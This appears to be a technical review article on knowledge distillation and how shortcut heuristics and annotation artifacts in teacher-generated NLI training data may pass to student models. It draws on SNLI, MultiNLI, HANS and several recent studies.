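# What students inherit from the shortcuts hidden in teacher-generated training data

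## How a teacher's shortcut could reach its student

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Developers use it to transfer the abilities of a large, expensive model to a small, cheap one, or to produce training data that people would take too long to write. The student learns the regularities in that output, including unintended ones. Some of these are shortcuts, also called spurious heuristics, which are rules that predict the right answer on the training data but fail once the accidental correlation behind them is gone. One such rule, which works fairly well on some well-known datasets, is that a sentence containing *not* contradicts the sentence it is paired with. A teacher that relies on a shortcut may pass it on to its student, but this is hard to show because the student could have learned the same rule from another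 source.

### What the teacher supplies

In 2006 Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

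$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. The student trains to match the teacher's flattened probabilities, called "soft targets", in place of the correct labels or alongside them. Soft targets carry more information than a label. A teacher that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and their ratio reflects how the teacher generalises. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it trained on labels alone. It made 74 when it also trained to match the soft targets of a large network, which made 67.

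For a language model the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss after a stretch of text $c$ as

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for token $a$ and $\pi$ the student's. Computing this takes access to the teacher's probabilities. The alternative is to let the teacher write and then train the student to predict the teacher's text, token by token, as if a person had written it. That takes nothing but the text, so it also works with a commercial model behind an interface.

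Teachers can produce several kinds of training text. In the simplest case, the teacher only labels existing inputs. *Position* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that it is simple, that providers of closed models often withhold the reasoning, and that written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer. A teacher can also write both the inputs and the labels. Or it can add a rationale, which is the written reasoning that accompanies an answer. A step-by-step rationale is called a chain of thought. Rationales are answer-blind if the teacher writes them without seeing the correct answer, and answer-conditioned if the teacher is shown the answer and asked to reach it. The teacher and student may be copies of the same model. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher copy sees the problem and a reference solution, while the student copy sees only the problem.

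A common safeguard is the correctness filter, which keeps a teacher's output only if its final answer is right. It does not check the reasoning that led to that answer.

### Natural language inference and its artifacts

Much of what researchers know about finding shortcuts in text comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

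Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford corpus (SNLI) by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking them to write one new caption that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. The examples in the instructions for "Two dogs are running through a field" were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus, which has 570,152 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used much the same procedure to build its successor, MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction.

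People who have to write thousands of false captions develop habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label, though the task should be nearly impossible without the premise. On MultiNLI it got about 53%. To contradict a caption, workers had negated it or written that the people in it were asleep. They had added a purpose to make a neutral sentence, and replaced "dog" with "animal" to make an entailed one. Some of these habits can be traced to the instructions, which used examples about dogs.

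Features like these are called artifacts. They come from how people or models wrote the dataset, and they reveal the label without the reasoning the task requires. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists other names for the phenomenon, including "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics". The test for artifacts is the partial-input baseline, a classifier that is given only part of each input. For NLI, this is a hypothesis-only baseline, which researchers still run eight years later. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are the top words for contradiction.

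Models that see both the premise and the hypothesis use these artifacts too. Gururangan and colleagues found that the best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the SNLI test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Removing the artifacts afterwards is difficult because it can create new ones. If a curator deletes the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and then predicts that an example is not a contradiction.

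Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same baseline on ten datasets at about the same time, and it beat the commonest-label guess on six. They also supplied the simplest way to see which words are responsible:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

This is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under label $l$. In their SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The words still need to be checked when a partial-input score is high. On one of the ten datasets, the baseline reached 86.6% against 65.4%, partly because it could guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Those guesses rely on knowledge about the world, which is arguably legitimate and a poor example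 of an artifact.

Ranking words by $p(l \mid w)$ has an obvious flaw: any word that occurs once gets a perfect score. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a significance test. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single word should carry any information about the label, so that with three balanced labels each word should fall under each label a third of the time ($p_0 = 1/3$). For a word that occurs $n$ times, with an observed share $\hat p$ under some label, they compute

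$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

"Nobody", with all 52 of its uses under one label, scores about 10. A word that occurs once scores at most 1.4, while a word that occurs 50,000 times, with only 36% of its uses under one label, scores above 12. The threshold for significance is roughly 5 after correcting for the 28,000 words in the vocabulary. The test therefore finds common words that are only slightly associated with a label, which a ranking misses. On SNLI, the strongest markers of the neutral class are "for" and "to". Such words affect models' predictions. When Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, its average probability for the associated label was 8 to 15 points higher for high-$z$ words than for low-$z$ ones.

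The assumption is open to objection, since "amazing" really does predict a favourable film review, and someone who only wants to sort reviews has no reason to ignore it. But the statistic measures the skew whether or not one calls it illegitimate, which is enough for comparing a teacher's data with a student's behaviour. The paper also provides a useful model of a biased writer. If there are two labels and the writer discards a fraction $r$ of the drafts that pair a word with the "wrong" label, the word falls under the favoured label with probability $1/(2-r)$. This probability does not depend on the number of examples, so generating more data from the same teacher does not reduce the skew and only makes it easier to detect.

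Word counts cannot reveal a shortcut that depends on how the two sentences relate. Finding one requires a challenge set, a collection of test examples on which a specific shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known one, HANS, which tests for three suspected heuristics. The last column shows how many MultiNLI training pairs support each heuristic and how many contradict it.

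| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted | For / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

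HANS has 10,000 examples per heuristic, and the heuristic gives the right answer in half of them. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly perfect on that half. On the other half they mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on the same test but did about equally well on both halves, so the heuristics don't explain their errors.

### Three routes

The most visible way for a shortcut to reach the student is as an artifact in the training examples. A teacher that writes hypotheses may favour certain words for certain labels, as the crowd workers did, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) confirms that labels can be predicted from model-written hypotheses alone. A correctness filter can miss these artifacts because each example may be correct. Gururangan and colleagues stress the same point about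 the human-written data, where the fault lies in the distribution of examples.

A teacher's rationales can pass its reasoning habits to a student. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave Google's Gemini-Pro the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers". The model used the subsequence heuristic, concluding that the professor had recommended the bankers because the hypothesis "simply restates the same idea". A correctness filter would drop this rationale because the answer is wrong. But the heuristic gives the right answer for the HANS pair "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and "Tourists helped the lawyer", so the same bad argument would pass the filter and enter the training set. By the counts in the table, a teacher that accepted every hypothesis with full word overlap would be right on 89% of such pairs in MultiNLI, and the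 filter would keep the rationales for all of those correct answers. A structural constraint, such as requiring the teacher to write its reasoning as a runnable program, might stop more of them.

The remaining possible route is a corpus-level signal, a statistical pattern across many examples that no reader could find in any one of them. Hinton and colleagues found something similar in 2015 when they removed every 3 from the images on which the small network learned to copy the large one. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits. Text conveys much less of this information because it shows each sampled token but not the probabilities behind it, though a large enough sample approximates them.

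### Ruling out the other sources

A student that fails HANS exactly as its teacher does may have had the shortcut before training on the teacher's data. Yuan and colleagues tested chat models on HANS examples without further training, and Llama-2-Chat-13B got 99.7% of the subsequence items right where the heuristic works and 6.0% where it fails. A student built on that model would have looked like a striking case of transmission, whichever teacher's data it was trained on. These models are old, and the figures do not carry over to current ones.

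The shortcut may also come from the task inputs. Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, varied the cues in the teacher's training data separately from the cues in the data used for distillation. In one experiment, the teacher had learned only a hard rule about strings of bits. The distillation strings also contained an easy cue, which the teacher did not use. When this cue agreed with the hard rule in every string, the student never learned the hard rule. In their image experiments, a student learned to use a picture of clothing that its teacher had never trained on, because the picture was correlated with a cue that the teacher did use.

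Inheritance therefore has to mean how much the teacher's data changes a student's reliance on a shortcut, compared with a control student. A workable measure of reliance is accuracy when the shortcut gives the right answer minus accuracy when it gives the wrong one. For the Llama model above, this gap is 94 points. The prompt must stay fixed across the comparison, because changing it can change the gap. When Yuan and colleagues asked the same model to reason step by step, the gap went from 94 points to about minus 4 without any training.

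The easiest control to run is the student model before distillation. It accounts for what the student learned in pretraining, but it can't distinguish a shortcut learned from the teacher's data from one that any fine-tuning on the task would have brought out. The undistilled model may also score low just because it struggles with the answer format.

Comparing the teacher's student with one trained on the same amount of human-written data for the same task controls for the effect of fine-tuning. The second student is not a clean baseline, because human-written data can contain shortcuts too, as crowd workers' examples in SNLI do. But the comparison can show whether a teacher's text is worse than ordinary human-written text, which is often what a practitioner wants to know.

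The most informative control is a student trained on the same inputs, but with labels or explanations from a clean teacher, one without the shortcut. If the teachers also write the inputs, the two datasets must at least match in task, size and label balance. McCoy and colleagues ran a version of this comparison with datasets in place of teachers. They retrained their four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like examples that contradict the heuristics as often as they support them. Three of the four then did very well on HANS, and the fourth could not represent word order. Since the architectures had not changed, most of the original failure must have come from the training data. For distillation, the two teachers should differ in the shortcut and in as little else as possible. If the clean teacher is also more accurate or writes more, its student may do better on the challenge set for that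 reason alone.

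## Give-away words in inference data written by language models

The crowd workers' instructions for SNLI are public, so a language model can do the same writing task under nearly the same conditions. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2. Apart from some wording about the output format, the prompt matched what the workers had read, including the example captions about dogs. To contradict "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a crowd worker had written "There are two women in the living room", and GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool". Both answers are correct, but GPT-4 used the pool in thousands of other contradictions.

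### What a classifier learns without the premise

Each model wrote three hypotheses per premise for about a third of the premises in SNLI's training set. This gave 133,629 training pairs per model, plus 6,525 for evaluation. Proebsting and Poliak then checked the labels of 300 pairs from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for SNLI itself. They dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. Agreement was lowest for entailment, at 84% for GPT-4 and 70% for Mistral.

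They next trained hypothesis-only classifiers by fine-tuning BERT, a small pretrained language model, on each dataset. Their earlier paper on the experiment, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gives the accuracy of every classifier on every dataset:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
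|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

When the training and test data come from the same writer, the classifier gets 86–96% on the models' data and 72% on SNLI. The 96% for GPT-4 is about as high as Proebsting and Poliak's agreement with its labels, even though they had read both sentences. This is possible because the recorded label is the kind of caption GPT-4 was trying to write, which the classifier can recognise from the wording even when the caption doesn't fit the label. Filtering out incorrect examples would have changed little, since all 100 of the GPT-4 contradictions in the hand-checked sample were correct.

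The classifier doesn't need BERT's knowledge of language either. Proebsting and Poliak also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words, on the few most informative words in each dataset. With ten words, the classifiers for data from all three models passed 60% accuracy, where guessing gets about a third, while the one for SNLI barely beat guessing.

Surprisingly, a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scores 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses (top row), 16 points higher than on new human ones. GPT-4 must share many of the crowd workers' habits and follow them more regularly. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scores only 65% on human ones, presumably because the workers also had habits that GPT-4 lacks.

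It is unclear where GPT-4 got these habits. Its pretraining data may have included SNLI, in which case it could have learned the crowd workers' artifacts from there. Or the same instructions and photo captions may lead any writer to the same solutions. Proebsting and Poliak hoped to check for SNLI in the training data of models whose training sets are public, but the models they tried could not write accurate entailments. They did find that the models that generated their data were not copying SNLI word for word. A model's hypothesis and the human one for the same premise and label had an average word overlap of about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words.

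### Scoring the words

The significance test that Gardner and colleagues introduced can put human and model artifacts on one scale. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions. The most frequent give-away for contradiction in SNLI is "sleeping", with 1,747 uses, 84% of them in contradictions. With a base rate of one third,

$$z_{\text{swimming}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 16281}} \approx 159$$

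$$z_{\text{sleeping}} = \frac{0.84 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.333 \times 0.667 / 1747}} \approx 45$$

These scores are approximate. Rounding the shares to two decimals can alone move the score for "swimming" by more than a point, and a hypothesis that uses a word twice may count once or twice, depending on the counting method. The test also assumes that the uses are independent, which is doubtful when one model keeps repeating a phrase. But the threshold for significance on SNLI was about 5, so neither word is borderline.

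The table gives the same calculation for a few other words from Proebsting and Poliak's lists. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes one use per hypothesis.

| Writer | Word | Label | Share of uses under label | Uses | z | Share of label's hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | sleeping | contradiction | 84% | 1,747 | 45 | 3% |
| Crowd workers | Nobody | contradiction | 93% | 592 | 31 | 1% |
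| GPT-4 | swimming | contradiction | 92% | 16,281 | 159 | 34% |
| GPT-4 | to | neutral | 85% | 7,087 | 92 | 14% |
| Llama | person | entailment | 81% | 22,264 | 151 | 40% |
| Mistral | There | entailment | 99% | 16,707 | 180 | 37% |
| Mistral | The | contradiction | 81% | 38,491 | 198 | 70% |

"Swimming" and "sleeping" are about equally skewed, and most of the gap between their scores comes from frequency. A classifier that looks only for "sleeping" finds about 3% of the human contradictions, while one that looks only for "swimming" finds about a third of GPT-4's. This is why ten words go so far on the models' data. It is also why comparing shares alone would miss most of the difference between the human and the model datasets. (The scores grow with the square root of the number of uses, so they are comparable only between datasets of similar size, as these are.)

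The highest score in the table belongs to "The" with a capital letter, which a person reading Mistral's examples would hardly notice. In SNLI, "for" and "to" are only weak signs of the neutral class, and neither reaches a share of 80%. In GPT-4's data, their shares are 89% and 85%. A pattern that is weak in the crowd workers' writing is therefore strong in GPT-4's, which probably explains part of the 88%.

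### Where the words come from

Some give-away words appear in the prompt's dog examples. "Outdoors", from the true caption, marks entailment in all three models' data, and "There" marks it in GPT-4's and Mistral's. In Mistral's data, the markers of contradiction include "The", "sitting" and "couch", all from the false caption. In Llama's, the markers of neutral include "catch", from the caption about puppies running "to catch a stick". Proebsting and Poliak also list Llama's "Someone" as a copied word, but the example contains only "Some".

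This explanation is plausible because language models are known to copy features of their prompts. People do it too, as "couch" is also a give-away for contradiction in SNLI. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt. Rerunning the experiment with different examples would show how many of the give-away words depend on the examples.

Other give-aways come from answers that work for almost any input. SNLI's premises are captions of photos in which people are usually doing something, so a writer can contradict nearly all of them by naming an activity that rules out the one in the photo. Crowd workers often wrote that the people were sleeping. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. Llama's give-away words for contradiction include "celebrity", "fashion", "signing" and "autographs".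 Mistral also tended to express the label in the sentence's wording. Its markers of neutral include "may" and "could", each with 98% of its uses under that label, perhaps because it took "might be true" as an instruction about wording.

These tricks accumulate because a single model repeats them tens of thousands of times. SNLI had many writers, each with their own favourite solutions, and its guidelines told them not to reuse the same sentence. A model that gets each caption in a fresh prompt has no record of what it wrote for the previous one.

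The sampling settings probably made the repetition worse. Proebsting and Poliak used a temperature of 0.75, at which a model that considers one word four times as likely as another picks it about six times as often. They also excluded the least likely words, which together made up a tenth of the probability. They did not vary these settings, so the size of the effect is unknown. Low diversity is a general worry about model-written text and one reason *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed five kinds of such data, from task labels to free-form text.

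Das and colleagues distinguish first-order effects, the differences between model-written and human-written data, from second-order effects, the differences in the models that train on them. Proebsting and Poliak measured only first-order effects. They did not train an ordinary student with access to both sentences, and they cite earlier evidence that NLI models use the premise even when they could do well without it. So the 96% shows what a student could exploit, but not whether it would. The teachers are also models from 2023, and the data is their raw output. A developer today would use a stronger model and probably remove near-duplicates or ask for variety. That might eliminate repetitions like the swimming pool, but the case of "to" suggests that weaker regularities are harder to remove.

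### From single words to composite features

Counting words in the hypothesis alone misses a pattern in Proebsting and Poliak's data. When the premise mentions a woman, GPT-4's contradictions contain "man" and "suit" significantly more often than chance would predict, because GPT-4 sometimes contradicts a caption by swapping the person's gender. This can happen even if "man" does not predict contradiction in general.

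Counting longer phrases helps a little. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) scored pairs of adjacent words in SNLI and found that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions. But counting phrases doesn't capture sentence length, which Gururangan and colleagues had found informative. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

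Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use a language model to propose the features. Their main test used MultiNLI and two classifiers trained on it, BERT and the related but more heavily pretrained RoBERTa. UNMASK gives OpenAI's GPT-4o 5,000 unlabeled training pairs in batches of 40 and asks for up to five surface patterns per batch. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line checks whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. After these repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 candidates remained.

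UNMASK then runs the code on the labelled pairs and measures how strongly each pattern is associated with a label. It uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test, corrected for the number of patterns tried, on both the discovery data and a held-out 30%. From the patterns that pass, UNMASK keeps ten that do well on a combination of odds ratio, precision and the share of the label's examples they cover.

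So far this is a more flexible version of counting words, and it says nothing about the classifier. UNMASK first checks whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on pairs where the pattern is present but the label is wrong. It then has GPT-4o edit pairs $x_j$ to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair $x_j'$ without knowing the intended answer. For the $n$ pairs that pass, UNMASK computes the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

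$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\,p(y \mid x_j') - p(y \mid x_j)\,\right]$$

If the probability drops by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant, UNMASK concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including familiar ones such as negation in the hypothesis and a large word overlap between the sentences. The biggest drop, 15 points, came from a pattern that barely predicts the label, which is that the sentences share more than two words. Only 39% of the pairs with this pattern are entailments, but 88% of all entailed pairs have it. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, pairs a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis, and it failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong association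 in the data need not become a shortcut in the model. However, they had only 27 usable edits for this pattern, and by their own estimate the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop was still 7 points, so BERT may well use the pattern.

The edits are imperfect. In the worked example, GPT-4o rewrote a hypothesis about temples in Nepal to say that they "cannot use the pagoda form". The code counts the negation as removed because its word list has "can't" and "not" but not "cannot". Edits that alter how the two sentences relate matter more. When a human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits, 5 had drifted from entailment or contradiction towards neutral. Even a perfect classifier would lower its probability for the old label on such pairs, so if a tenth of the edits drift that far, the average could fall by up to 10 points without any shortcut.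 Most of the drops for contradiction patterns are between 7 and 10 points. RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and showed no significant drop on three patterns where BERT did, so drift alone is unlikely to explain BERT's results on those three. GPT-4o also removes all the detected patterns in a pair together, so the drop is an upper bound on what any one of them contributes.

The causal test helps with the objection that "amazing" is a legitimate clue in a film review. On two collections of film reviews, UNMASK found words of praise and criticism with odds ratios around 5. Removing them while keeping the review's sentiment changed BERT's predictions by less than a point on average, and of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test, none passed. This experiment used one classifier and one random seed.

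### Is it better than counting words?

Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with the word-association method of Gururangan and colleagues, which ranks words by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

When the labels are balanced, this gives the same ranking as $p(l \mid w)$. They fed each method's top features into the same debiasing procedure. A small auxiliary model makes predictions from those features alone, and the main model trains in combination with it, so the main model gains less from learning the same features. Better features should then make the BERT classifier do better on HANS. The last column covers the HANS items where the lexical-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer.

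| Source of features | Random seeds | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, overlap misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 3 | 84.6% | 52.4% | 9.5% |
| PMI | 1 | 84.0% | 60.5% | 40.1% |
| PMI with UNMASK's statistical tests | 1 | 84.1% | 60.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the tests | 1 | 84.3% | 60.5% | 39.9% |
| UNMASK | 3 | 83.7% | 63.8% | 54.3% |

UNMASK's 14-point lead over PMI in the last column is very uncertain. Its figure is an average of 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, and the lowest of these is below all three single-seed baselines. Composite features could plausibly help here, since no single word can express overlap between two sentences, but this comparison can't show how much.

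The evidence is stronger for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, because every method ran with three seeds. The measure is accuracy on the worst-scoring of 16 groups, defined by the label and the demographic group that a comment mentions. With a debiasing method that retrains only the classifier's last layer, UNMASK's features gave 71.8%, against 64.8% for PMI and 68.2% for PMI with the statistical tests. PMI's ten words were all insults, while UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups without using the demographic labels. But with the auxiliary-model method from the table above, PMI scored 69.3% and UNMASK 66.0%, so which features are better depends on the debiasing method.

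Ravuru and Srivastava did not apply UNMASK to a teacher's data, but it would suit that use. The same line of code can count a pattern in the teacher's examples and in human-written ones, and the same edited pairs can test both the teacher's student and a control student. A full run on MultiNLI cost less than ten dollars in model calls. UNMASK would still miss shortcuts that a simple check on the text can't express, such as a bias towards certain topics or a writing style.

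## Word overlap in students of synthetic data and of debiased teachers

Proebsting and Poliak showed that model-written inference data contains artifacts a student could exploit, but they did not train an ordinary student on it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained ordinary students on such data and studied word overlap between the two sentences instead of single words. They expected training on a model's text to make a student better at ordinary inference and worse on HANS, where the overlap heuristics mislead. They found this pattern at only one of six starting points.

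### A teacher and a student built on the same model

The teacher and the student both start from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned the teacher on MultiNLI to write new examples. Each prompt contains a label, and the teacher writes a premise and a hypothesis to fit it. Zhang and Pavlick kept all 1,819,813 pairs that had both sentences in the expected format, without checking the labels.

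The student is Llama-2-7B with an added output layer that chooses among the three labels. Six versions of it first trained on 0, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 100,000 or 391,722 MultiNLI pairs. Each version then trained on a further 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs. These were more MultiNLI pairs as a control ("original"), a random sample of the teacher's pairs ("synthetic"), or a selection of the teacher's pairs in which every entailment has full word overlap and no other pair does ("biased").

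On MultiNLI, students that started with little training improved, and with enough synthetic pairs did about as well as with original ones. Students that had already seen most of MultiNLI gained little from either. On HANS, the synthetic data helped less or hurt more than the original data in most settings, but the difference was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had expected. Only the student that started from 20,000 pairs got better on MultiNLI while getting worse on HANS. The one that started from the full training set also got a fair amount worse on HANS, though its score did not fall steadily as the synthetic set grew. A result at a single starting point is weak evidence here because HANS scores can vary widely between training runs, as they did with UNMASK, and Zhang and Pavlick do not mention repeat runs.

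The gap between synthetic and original data may reflect a little inheritance. It may also come from mislabelled or clumsy pairs, which the teacher's unfiltered output probably contains and which could hurt a student on any difficult test. A clean teacher, such as a copy of the generator trained on MultiNLI plus counterexamples to the heuristic, would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and Pavlick did not train one. Their examples also contain no rationales, so the student could learn the heuristic only from how the pairs were labelled.

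### Why twice the overlap changed so little

Zhang and Pavlick counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise:

| Data | Label | Pairs | With full overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | entailment | 631,992 | 24,360 | 3.85% |
| Synthetic | neutral | 562,822 | 690 | 0.12% |
| Synthetic | contradiction | 624,999 | 1,504 | 0.24% |
| Original | entailment | 130,541 | 2,139 | 1.64% |
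| Original | neutral | 130,573 | 69 | 0.05% |
| Original | contradiction | 130,608 | 172 | 0.13% |

Overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic entailments as in the original ones, which looks like a teacher exaggerating the heuristic. But a student that meets an overlapping pair has to guess its label, so what matters to it is how often such a pair is an entailment:

$$p_{\text{synthetic}} = \frac{24360}{24360+690+1504} \approx 91.7\%$$

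$$p_{\text{original}} = \frac{2139}{2139+69+172} \approx 89.9\%$$

A classifier that knew only that the words overlap would minimize its training loss by predicting entailment with a probability equal to this share. The synthetic data therefore raises the best prediction by about two percentage points. The heuristic is right about 9 times for every time it is wrong in the original data, and about 11 times in the synthetic data. Gardner and colleagues define artifacts by the same conditional probability, and a word or pattern can become much more frequent without changing that probability.

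Bayes' rule shows why the share stayed almost the same. Writing $O$ for overlap, $E$ for entailment and $l$ for any of the three labels,

$$p(E \mid O) = \frac{p(O \mid E)\,p(E)}{\sum_l p(O \mid l)\,p(l)}$$

If the teacher made overlap twice as common under every label, the factor of two would cancel. The actual factors were 2.35 for entailment, 2.32 for neutral and 1.83 for contradiction. The smaller increase for contradiction accounts for most of the two-point rise.

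Frequency still affects how much practice a student gets with the heuristic. By these rates, the largest training sets would contain roughly the following numbers of overlapping pairs:

| Training set (73,080 pairs) | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, not entailed | Heuristic right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 45 | 90% |
| Synthetic | 940 | 90 | 91% |
| Biased | 24,360 | 0 | 100% |

The synthetic set has more than twice as many examples that support the heuristic, but also about twice as many counterexamples. Little in it would be new to a student already trained on all of MultiNLI.

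Some counterexamples are more useful than others, and the percentages don't reflect this. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of MultiNLI's 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. If few of the supporting pairs have the same negation pattern, the heuristic is right on about 94% of the remaining overlapping pairs. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) makes the general point that features can reveal a label in combination even when each is uninformative alone. Zhang and Pavlick did not examine what kind of counterexamples their teacher wrote.

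A few hundred well-chosen counterexamples can make a model rely less on word overlap. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added MultiNLI sentences with the subject and object swapped, labelled as not entailed by the original. Adding 1,215 of these, less than half a percent of the training set, raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on items in the HANS test set where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. On the HANS items that swap subject and object, 101 examples brought accuracy to 53%, and 405 brought it to 100%. Shuffled sentences with random labels did not help, and sentences turned into the passive helped much less. A teacher could therefore write many overlapping entailments and still train a student to resist the heuristic, as long as it also wrote some counterexamples with subject and object swapped.

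The teacher may have stayed close to MultiNLI's 90% because it sampled its text. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos that could show either a nurse or a doctor, in a dataset that labels two thirds of them "nurse". A classifier that always gives the most likely label will call all of them nurses, while one that samples labels according to their probabilities keeps the share at two thirds. In the paper's language experiments, toxicity and repetition grew much less over repeated rounds of training when the model sampled than when it searched for the most likely text. Zhang and Pavlick's teacher must have sampled, because its prompts differ only in the label, and always taking the most likely next word would have kept producing the same three examples. A teacher that labels existing pairs usually gives its top answer, so it could push the 90% much closer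 to 100%.

The biased set tests a share of 100%, where every entailment has full overlap and no other pair does. A student can pick out all the entailments by overlap alone, and only has to learn how neutral pairs differ from contradictions. As training went on, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS items where overlap misleads, so a student can learn the heuristic from the teacher's text if the share is high enough. The biased students did worst on almost every test. Zhang and Pavlick tried nothing between the natural share and 100%, so the share at which the damage starts is unknown.

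### Training on 10% and 90% spurious data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The patterns did not come from a teacher model, so the experiment measures how students respond to contaminated data, whatever its source.

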